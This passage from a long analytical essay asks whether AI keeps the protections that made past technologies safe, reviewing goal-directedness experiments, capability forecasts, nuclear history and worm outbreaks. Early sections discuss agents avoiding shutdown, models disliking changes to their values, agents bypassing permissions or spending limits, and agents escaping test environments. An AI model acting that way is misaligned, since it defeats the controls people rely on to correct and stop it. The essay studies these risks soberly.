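Thorstad objects by replacing the shutdown state with a network he calls Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains ten states and the room still has three, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 10 out of every 13 assignments. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would then enter Dreamland and stay there. If that conclusion is right, engineers have an easy fix. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see all ten states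 as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad adds that training doesn't assign goals at random. Similarly, someone brought up to help old ladies across the road did not narrowly escape becoming a person who robs them, even though there are many ways to harm an old lady.

These are good objections to using the theorems as forecasts, but they don't address the simpler argument that an agent usually has to keep running to finish its task, which gives it some reason to avoid being shut down. It may have stronger reasons to allow a shutdown, such as a trained disposition to obey.

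Some kinds of training may supply those reasons more than others. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models have broadly human-like goals because they learned by imitating human text. Newer reasoning models go through a further training stage that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a game-playing program known for unconventional strategies, and the article suggests that it could make later models less human-like.

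Thorstad shows that nobody has established that advanced AI would by default seek to disempower humanity. But AI can undermine its safeguards without seeking power. Boilers had no goals, so they never tried to get around their safeguards. That protection is already lost if an AI agent sometimes bypasses a permission setting to finish a report, even if the agent has no interest in ruling anyone.

### What experiments have measured

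Researchers have tried to measure whether language models use their abilities to reach a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by comparing a model's score with what it could have achieved by using all its skills:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score within its abilities − random score)

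The researchers gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with up to five simulated blocks, and ran each model 30 times on every task. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings, so a careful model would measure each block several times. Suppose random choices gave towers averaging 15 cm and a model's full skill would give 17 cm. If the model averaged 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness would be 0.75, because it achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement. To estimate full skill, the researchers tested how accurately each model measured a block when that was its only job, then simulated 10,000 attempts with that accuracy.

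Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead after measuring each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are out of date. The test also covers only the goal in the prompt, not goals a model acquired in training. A low score shows that a model makes less than full effort, and such a model may still bypass a safeguard to save effort.

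In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the use of means to an end more directly. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate a grid. When a locked door blocked the path, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17 percent of runs. They also found a rough map of the grid in the model's internal activity, along with traces of plans several moves ahead. So even a small model can pursue an intermediate goal because the main goal requires it, though it also sometimes pursues things that only look like goals.

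Neither experiment tests whether models have lasting aims of their own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such aims by asking 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome a utility, a number estimating how much the model favours it. The larger the model, the better these numbers predicted its choices. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A in fewer than 1 percent of sampled sets of three outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time.

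Some of these preferences bear on instrumental convergence. Larger models more consistently valued intermediate situations as means to good outcomes. They also disliked outcomes in which their values would change, and disliked larger changes more. But they strongly disfavoured outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models actively resist attempts to change them.

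Critics reply that such preferences are less stable than a single ranking suggests. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In a car accident dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Even with the wording and order of the options held fixed, no single ranking with random noise could explain the models' choices. The researchers suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. This often predicted choices better, but it can't be the whole explanation, because their method found only one ranking in some of the inconsistent models.

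The two results conflict less than they seem to. Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time to pass. A model that picked A over C only 60 percent of the time would fail without forming a cycle. Chawla and colleagues also tested fairly small models, and Mazeika and colleagues found that consistency grows with size. Large models may therefore have fairly consistent preferences, but consistency on one kind of question is weak evidence of a lasting aim.

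In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models act on their preferences. They first repeated the choice experiment on seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Three AI judges compared the results without knowing which outcome had been promised.

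The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than having nothing at stake. A direct appeal for effort did improve the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were able to do better and the judges were able to detect it.

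This is the best evidence so far against treating a model's stated preferences as aims it will work towards. But Zhou and Ackerman did not test the newest models, and writing a better essay is only one way to pursue an outcome. They also found that the models did worse work when success would fund something harmful. That work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no such outcome attached. The gap between stated choices and behaviour also weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o, since what a model says it would refuse to do only roughly predicts what it does.

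Other studies suggest that AI agents don't yet hold on to goals very well. For *Push Your Agent* (2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues asked the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to collect a set number of valid items from software repositories. The agents completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of nine attempts per condition succeeded at 100 items. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists drifting goals, distractions and accumulated errors among the remaining obstacles to long-term commitment. For *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues let five models choose their own goals. Most of the models either kept exploiting the first solution they found or performed surprisingly badly, while people explored gradually and differed from one another.

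Much of this weakness comes from limited ability, which developers are trying hard to overcome. An agent that can't keep count up to 100 is less useful to its owner, so developers have a commercial incentive to make agents more persistent, which would also make a misdirected agent harder to stop.

### AI agents deployed in 2026

Lack of goals no longer protects people from AI agents as it did from boilers. The agents that companies sell in 2026 plan across situations, pursue intermediate goals and try another approach when one fails. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments. There is much less evidence that deployed agents have lasting aims of their own, and Zhou and Ackerman's results count against the most direct evidence for such aims.

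Many other AI systems still lack goals, such as those that only sort images or translate text, and developers could choose to build more systems this way. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AI differs from other technologies because it learns to achieve goals without anyone telling it how. He proposes that developers build "Tool AI", which would not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. This would keep some of the protection that came from earlier technologies' lack of goals, but developers would have to give up the agents that save users the most work.

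Losing this condition would not be enough to make a technology unsafe. An agent that evades a spending limit to complete a purchase has defeated a safeguard, but the worst result is an unwanted bill. To cause an irrecoverable outcome, an agent would also need the means to do damage on that scale, and people would have to fail to stop it in time. However, those other conditions would have to withstand more, because a limit on damage that was adequate against random faults may be inadequate against a system that searches for ways around it.

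## Bounded capability

The bounded-capability explanation is that no single failure of a past technology could do irrecoverable damage. A steam engine could release only the energy in its boiler. It stood in one place or ran along a track, so its failures hurt whoever was nearby. It stopped when people stopped shovelling coal. It couldn't copy itself, and a second engine took about as much iron and labour to build as the first.

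These limits hold whatever makes the device fail. A saboteur can choose the worst moment to burst a boiler, but the explosion will be no larger than an accidental one.

The explanation works less well for harms that add up. One car's exhaust has almost no effect on the climate, but limits on what each engine could do didn't restrict how many were built.

### How far three failures reached

| Failure | Reach | What limited it |
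|---|---|---|
| Boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, 1905 | One factory and its surroundings; 58 deaths | The heat stored in one boiler |
| Blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, 2003 | About 50 million people without power, most for less than two days; roughly 100 deaths | The edges of the connected grid |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 1986 | Fallout across much of Europe; about 30 deaths within months and perhaps thousands later | The fuel in one reactor |

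A boiler explosion can wreck a factory but not a town, because a boiler stores too little energy. When one bursts, some of its hot water flashes into steam and pushes outwards. By a rough calculation, five tonnes of water at ten times atmospheric pressure release about 280 megajoules this way, roughly the energy of 65 kilograms of TNT.

The blackout reached further because a grid is connected. When one line fails, its load moves to other lines, which may then overload. But the failure can spread only where the wires carry it. Quebec kept its power because it exchanges electricity with its neighbours through links that don't pass on such disturbances. Most of the equipment survived, so operators could restart it.

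Wind carried radioactive material from Chernobyl across national borders, but the reactor held a fixed amount of it. Fallout also thins out with distance, decays over time and can't make more of itself. Reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 to explode like a nuclear bomb. Safety systems make such accidents less likely, but the amount and type of fuel limited how severe this one could be.

### Nuclear weapons

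Nuclear weapons removed most of the limit on energy. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, and less than one kilogram of it split. The explosion still equalled about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, more than 200,000 times the energy of the boiler above. Hydrogen bombs released even more energy, and their designers couldn't always predict how much. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists expected a yield of about 6 million tonnes and got 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing.

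The danger from nuclear weapons comes from having thousands of them under command systems that could launch many within an hour, since one bomb alone can't end humanity. Soot from burning cities might then block enough sunlight to cause famine far from any target. A single mistaken order could therefore do far more damage than the failure of any boiler or reactor.

Nuclear bombs remained hard to copy because each one needs its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and bomb-makers usually enrich uranium until this form makes up about 90 percent of it. Enrichment is slow and expensive because the two main forms of uranium are chemically almost identical. More than 80 percent of the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, went on making fissile material and building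 the plants for it.

Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, calls it lucky that nuclear weapons need rare substances, refined at great expense in facilities unsuited to other purposes. He sees no reason we should have expected this in advance. He thinks that if household ingredients had been enough, wide knowledge of the recipe could very plausibly have ended civilisation. The scarcity of uranium-235 is also partly an accident of timing. It decays faster than the common form of uranium, and about two billion years ago it made up about 3 percent of natural uranium, enough for a chain reaction to start by itself in an ore deposit in Gabon.

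### Drawing inventions from an urn

The idea of easily made nuclear weapons comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, but it couldn't put one back, because people can't un-invent things.

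In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between sheets of glass. If one person in a million wanted to do this, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no world authority can solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause such devastation. His remedies are much stronger policing and global governance, which he acknowledges would bring their own dangers.

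We can't tell from the urn metaphor how many black balls there are. A long run of safe draws is some reason to think they are rare, since survival is evidence of low risk, as Thomas argued about volcanoes. But this inference assumes that later draws resemble earlier ones, and more advanced science may reach parts of the urn that steam and electricity never did.

### Physics, institutions and luck

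One accident shows how much safety depended on things other than bounded capability once nuclear bombs existed. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of its arming sequence. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe.

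On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five missiles launched from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a false alarm. An explosion at Goldsboro would have been a local disaster, whereas a Soviet launch in response to the false alarm could have started a war that killed a large part of humanity.

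Physics largely explains why only governments have built nuclear weapons. Sandberg reviews attempts to ban technologies and finds that bans can work when the infrastructure is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. Governments couldn't keep the basic nuclear secrets, but they could restrict access to materials and key components, and he thinks they did this more through political pressure than legal rules. Physics therefore made it possible for institutions to limit the spread of the weapons.

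Physics doesn't explain why countries with nuclear weapons haven't used them on each other. Fear of retaliation, safety switches, sensible officers and luck probably all helped, but we can't tell from the record how much each contributed. Suppose the yearly chance of nuclear war has been constant since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country with the bomb. The probability of 77 years without a nuclear war is 0.93 if the yearly chance was 0.1 percent, 0.46 if it was 1 percent, and about 0.10 if it was 3 percent. The record is evidence against a risk of 3 percent a year, but it is only twice as likely under a risk of 0.1 percent as under 1 percent.

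This supports the bounded-capability explanation more than it might seem to. A physical limit remained on who could build the weapons, so safety hasn't required everyone in the world to behave well. Safety came to depend on a switch and a duty officer only where there was no longer a physical limit.

### The dispute over AI's ceiling

Whether AI has comparable limits depends partly on how capable it can become. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the question should be about power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI should be compared with people who use AI.

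Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They want to stop capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. People who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, tend to think this is hopeless and focus on making sure powerful systems wouldn't want to harm us.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect human performance to be near the limit in many areas. They think few real tasks are like chess, where machines beat people because fast calculation matters. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and keep control of the whole system. In many other areas, much of the remaining error comes from chance, which more intelligence won't remove.

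They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple tools. They also predict that it won't do so at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to existing tests of persuasion because the subjects had so little to lose by being persuaded. Some subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity.

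The AI Futures Project agrees that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason to think the limit is at the human level. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best forecasters. Then the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better, and later researchers improved on their results with teams and better ways of combining predictions. At each stage, an observer could have mistaken the current best for the maximum. Evolution also never selected people for their ability to forecast elections, so it would be surprising if humans had reached the limit. The group concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the room for improvement may be small.

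To answer doubts about whether "intelligence" means anything, the group cites a half-joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses similar arguments to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. Size has no single measure either, since a long thin snake can be longer than a person but weigh less, yet a jumbo jet is larger than a person by both measures.

The AI Futures Project has the better argument about a general ceiling on capability, though it hasn't shown how far AI could exceed people at forecasting or persuasion. Even if both predictions were right, they would do little to limit the damage. A system that forecasts elections no better than a good analyst might still find software flaws faster than companies can fix them. Ten thousand copies of a system that is only competent at fraud could deceive ten thousand people at once. The comparison with people who use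 AI is reassuring only if defenders have systems about as good as the systems causing harm.

### Capability in late 2026

The best human work has not limited what AI can do in mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n grids of numbers grows as n to the power 2.25. Andreas Maier describes the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Decades of research had reduced the exponent from 3 to only about 2.37. OpenAI also released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

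Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that mathematics is like chess, because a computer can check each step and chance plays no part. But finding software flaws has some of the same features, and it matters much more than mathematics does for the damage AI can do.

The most detailed evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

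*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

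METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so to avoid helping other developers.

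A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power for training and through better algorithms. If training power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve by more than the overall speed-up, and Cotra estimates two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments, and in a simple model both count equally:

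algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because researchers find the easier improvements first. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. If such gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But if doubling the pace takes about ten times the labour, limited computing power is holding progress back considerably.

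In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But by late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

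A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and "major factor" doesn't specify how much faster the work is going. There may also be a real difference between the two companies, for example in how much research time they spend waiting for experiments. The evidence for acceleration is fairly good at Anthropic and mixed at Google DeepMind. Future measurements may not be much clearer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

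### Which limits remain

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. The strongest models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, housed in data centres that are expensive and easy to see. This fits Sandberg's description of a technology that governments can control. However, businesses everywhere want chips, while enrichment plants have few other uses. Sandberg finds that bans tend to fail when demand is strong and many parties are involved. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of ability, whereas a uranium bomb will always need more than a few grams of uranium.

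Physical production is another limit. An AI system that designs a weapon still needs somebody to build it. Research faces similar delays, and i-SCOOP, summarising a Google DeepMind report on the path to superintelligence, notes that even fully automated researchers have to run experiments and wait for the results. Sensemaker lists further obstacles from the same report, including shortages of data, the demand for chips and energy, and the chance that AI research gets harder. These obstacles could greatly slow the growth of capability, but they don't ensure that it stops at a safe level. They also give less protection against damage done through computers, where an attacker may need only software.

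An AI system's access limits what it can do with its abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system only the permissions it needs, adding circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold, and making its actions reversible. Unlike the limit set by the heat in a boiler, these limits last only as long as people maintain them, and companies can often get more work from an agent by loosening them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the possibility of an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They regard such a concentration of power as a bigger problem than AI accidents.

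The limit on copying has weakened most. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which anyone who has it can copy almost for free, though each running copy needs chips. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, and Sandberg explains that this largely failed because algorithms and code were easy to move. Published or stolen weights would be as hard to recall as that code.

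AI also differs from earlier technologies in its speed and range of tasks. An agent can take thousands of actions while its supervisor is asleep, so a failure can go further before anyone notices. A boiler had only a few ways to fail, but an AI model has many more because it can write software, answer questions about chemistry and send persuasive messages. Engineers could calculate a boiler's worst case from its size and pressure, but nobody can do this for an AI model, so evaluators have to test for dangerous abilities and may miss some. Such estimates can be wrong even with a physical theory, as when the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test underestimated its yield by a factor of two and a half.

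## Slow diffusion

The slow-diffusion explanation is that past technologies stayed safe because they spread slowly enough for people to learn about their dangers from the first few thousand users before everyone else adopted them. People can learn this way even when nobody can calculate a technology's worst case in advance. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions after its invention, took generations for steam and electricity.

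Suppose a new machine has a hidden fault, and engineers need T years to notice it, find the cause and prepare a repair. If the number of machines in use doubles every d years, then by the time the repair is ready

faulty machines = machines at the start × 2^(T/d)

If 1,000 machines share a fault that takes two years to repair, and the number of machines doubles every ten years, about 1,150 will be faulty by the end of those two years, compared with 256,000 if the number doubles every three months. How much slow diffusion protects people therefore depends on how fast a technology spreads compared with how fast they can repair it. Fossil-fuel engines spread over more than a century, but people took even longer to respond to their effect on the climate, so slow diffusion did little to limit that harm.

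When a technology spreads slowly, laws, skills and habits also have time to form, though people don't always use that time well. Britain began requiring drivers to hold a licence in 1904 but didn't make new drivers pass a test until 1935, when it already had more than two million motor vehicles.

### Stages and speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is when one person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process in which use grows, and it may require changes to organisations, norms and laws. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* like the pair's essay, split diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and list what slows each stage.

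| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | Main speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of whether the product helps its users | Turning a capable model into a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, concerns about safety |
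| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI researchers may be too attached to one design, the transformer, to find better ones quickly. Their argument concerns the stages after invention, so it doesn't depend on invention being slow.

Innovation is slowest where errors can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars rely on a similar feedback loop, in which better driving allows more realistic tests, and those tests supply better data. This process took over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the tests each time. Staff in organisations also know many things that nobody has written down, so developers may have to repeat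 the learning process in each organisation.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group thinks self-driving cars took decades because the software learned so little from each mile, and that later systems may learn at least as efficiently as people. This is a good reason not to treat two decades as a fixed limit on learning. However, developers also have to show that a car is safe. The US has roughly one road death per 100 million miles driven. To be 95 percent confident that a self-driving car does no worse, its developers would need about 300 million miles without a death, however quickly the software had learned.

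### Electric motors in American factories

The standard example of slow adaptation is the electrification of factories. Thomas Edison began selling electricity in 1882, and a year later electric motors were driving factory machinery. Yet by 1900 motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that their share was just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929.

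*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what factory owners had to change to use electric power. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned long steel shafts under the ceilings. Belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually they put a motor on each machine.

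The last step brought the largest gains. Without overhead shafts, owners could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. David and Wright report that manufacturing output relative to inputs of labour and capital grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cite David's earlier finding that electrification barely showed up in productivity figures until almost four decades after Edison began selling power.

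Those decades gave people time to make electricity safer. American engineers and insurers agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897, when motors still drove only a tiny part of factory machinery. Most factory workers who later used electric machines therefore started after basic wiring rules existed. This fits the explanation well, although it doesn't show how many more people would have died if motors had spread in five years.

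### Adoption lags across countries

Electricity did not spread unusually slowly. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), Comin and Hobijn used two centuries of data from 166 countries to estimate how long countries took to adopt 15 technologies after their invention. They inferred adoption dates from the shape of each country's usage curve. Use tends to rise steeply soon after a technology arrives and then flatten out, so a country whose curve is still steep probably adopted late. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to 1788, the estimated adoption dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

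The average lag was 47 years, or 45 in the published version (Comin and Hobijn, 2010). *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years. Both studies found much shorter lags for recent inventions.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years, Comin and Hobijn (2008) | Average lag in years, Fink and colleagues |
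|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | not included | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | not included | 2 |

These lags measure when a technology arrives in a country, so they are weak evidence of when most people there use it. In Comin and Hobijn's figures, the American lag for electricity is about 20 years, but electric motors did not drive most American factory machinery until more than 35 years after Edison's first power station opened.

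Comin and Hobijn found that the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption by a country fell by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began well before digital technology. In Fink and colleagues' data, the lag shrinks by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention. Extending that trend gives a typical lag of about eight years for something invented in 2022. The trend for technologies invented since 1990 gives only a year and a half, but it rests on three generations of mobile network, each of which could use existing phone companies, masts and customers. Solar power shows that a modern technology can still spread slowly when people have to build expensive equipment for it.

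The internet reached countries several times faster than electricity did, and it caused no irrecoverable outcome either. This suggests that a technology doesn't need half a century of gradual spread to be survivable, but the evidence is weak because the early internet could do only limited damage.

### Whether safety causes slowness

If a dangerous technology spread slowly and did little harm, the slow spread may have prevented the harm. People may also have insisted on safety, and meeting their demands took time. In that case, slow diffusion would be partly a result of the demand for safety, and forecasts that treat it as an independent cause of low harm would be too reassuring.

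According to David and Wright, factories adopted electric motors slowly before the 1920s largely because owners couldn't profitably replace steam- and water-powered plants that still worked. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper in real terms until after about 1914. These obstacles would have slowed a dangerous motor as much as a safe one, so slow diffusion could have been a real cause of safety in this case.

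Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns also slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes uses. They compiled about 50 ways organisations use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these organisations still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because developers find it hard to anticipate every condition a complex model will operate under.

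The health-software company Epic, for example, built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Such failures give hospitals good reason to wait before adopting new tools, and regulators often require them to.

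Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo had a cautious reputation and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively and then lost its licence, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They think safety helped cause commercial success. Their four examples, which include Tesla, are too few to rule out other causes, such as Waymo's rich parent company, but losing a licence clearly does slow a company down.

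The distinction matters because delay makes a product safer only if somebody uses the time. Years of clinical trials make a new drug safer to prescribe, but years in a warehouse would not. Cost can delay a technology even when nobody has noticed the danger, but this protection weakens as the technology gets cheaper. Caution can be aimed at the riskiest uses, but it fails when buyers don't see the risk or when the harm would fall on somebody else. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media, with its recommendation algorithms, as a case that went differently from cars and aviation.

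### Software that skipped adoption

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network. Nobody has to decide to install it, so none of the usual obstacles to adoption apply.

The first worm to spread widely over the internet, written by Cornell University graduate student Robert Morris, appeared on 2 November 1988. Within hours it had infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers then connected, according to *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The worm used two software flaws and weak passwords, and its copies slowed computers until many became unusable. University experts led the effort to remove it, which took two days at most sites. It apparently did no permanent damage, but GAO concluded that a few changes to the program could have made the damage widespread.

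The Slammer worm, released on 25 January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red, a worm from 2001. Moore, Paxson and colleagues reconstructed Slammer's spread from network traffic in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003). The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, while Code Red had taken about 37 minutes to double. Slammer infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in all.

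Slammer spread quickly because it was small. The program was 376 bytes and fitted in a single packet, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses without waiting for replies. After about three minutes, the copies were together trying more than 55 million addresses a second and filling up the networks they spread through.

Many sites began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by human standards. But with infections doubling every 8.5 seconds, one infected machine could become more than 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Moore and colleagues concluded that people could not respond to such worms in time, so defences would have to be automatic. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, yet its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

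Microsoft had released a repair for the flaw about six months earlier, but the repair still had to go through the adoption stage, because somebody at each site had to hear about it and install it. After the 1988 worm, GAO had likewise found that some sites left known flaws open through neglect or lack of expertise. Slow diffusion therefore made these attacks worse, because it delayed the defence but not the worm.

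Even so, Slammer could infect only computers that ran certain Microsoft database software, which organisations had installed in the ordinary way. A new program can spread in minutes if people have spent years building the network and machines it runs on.

### How fast AI is spreading

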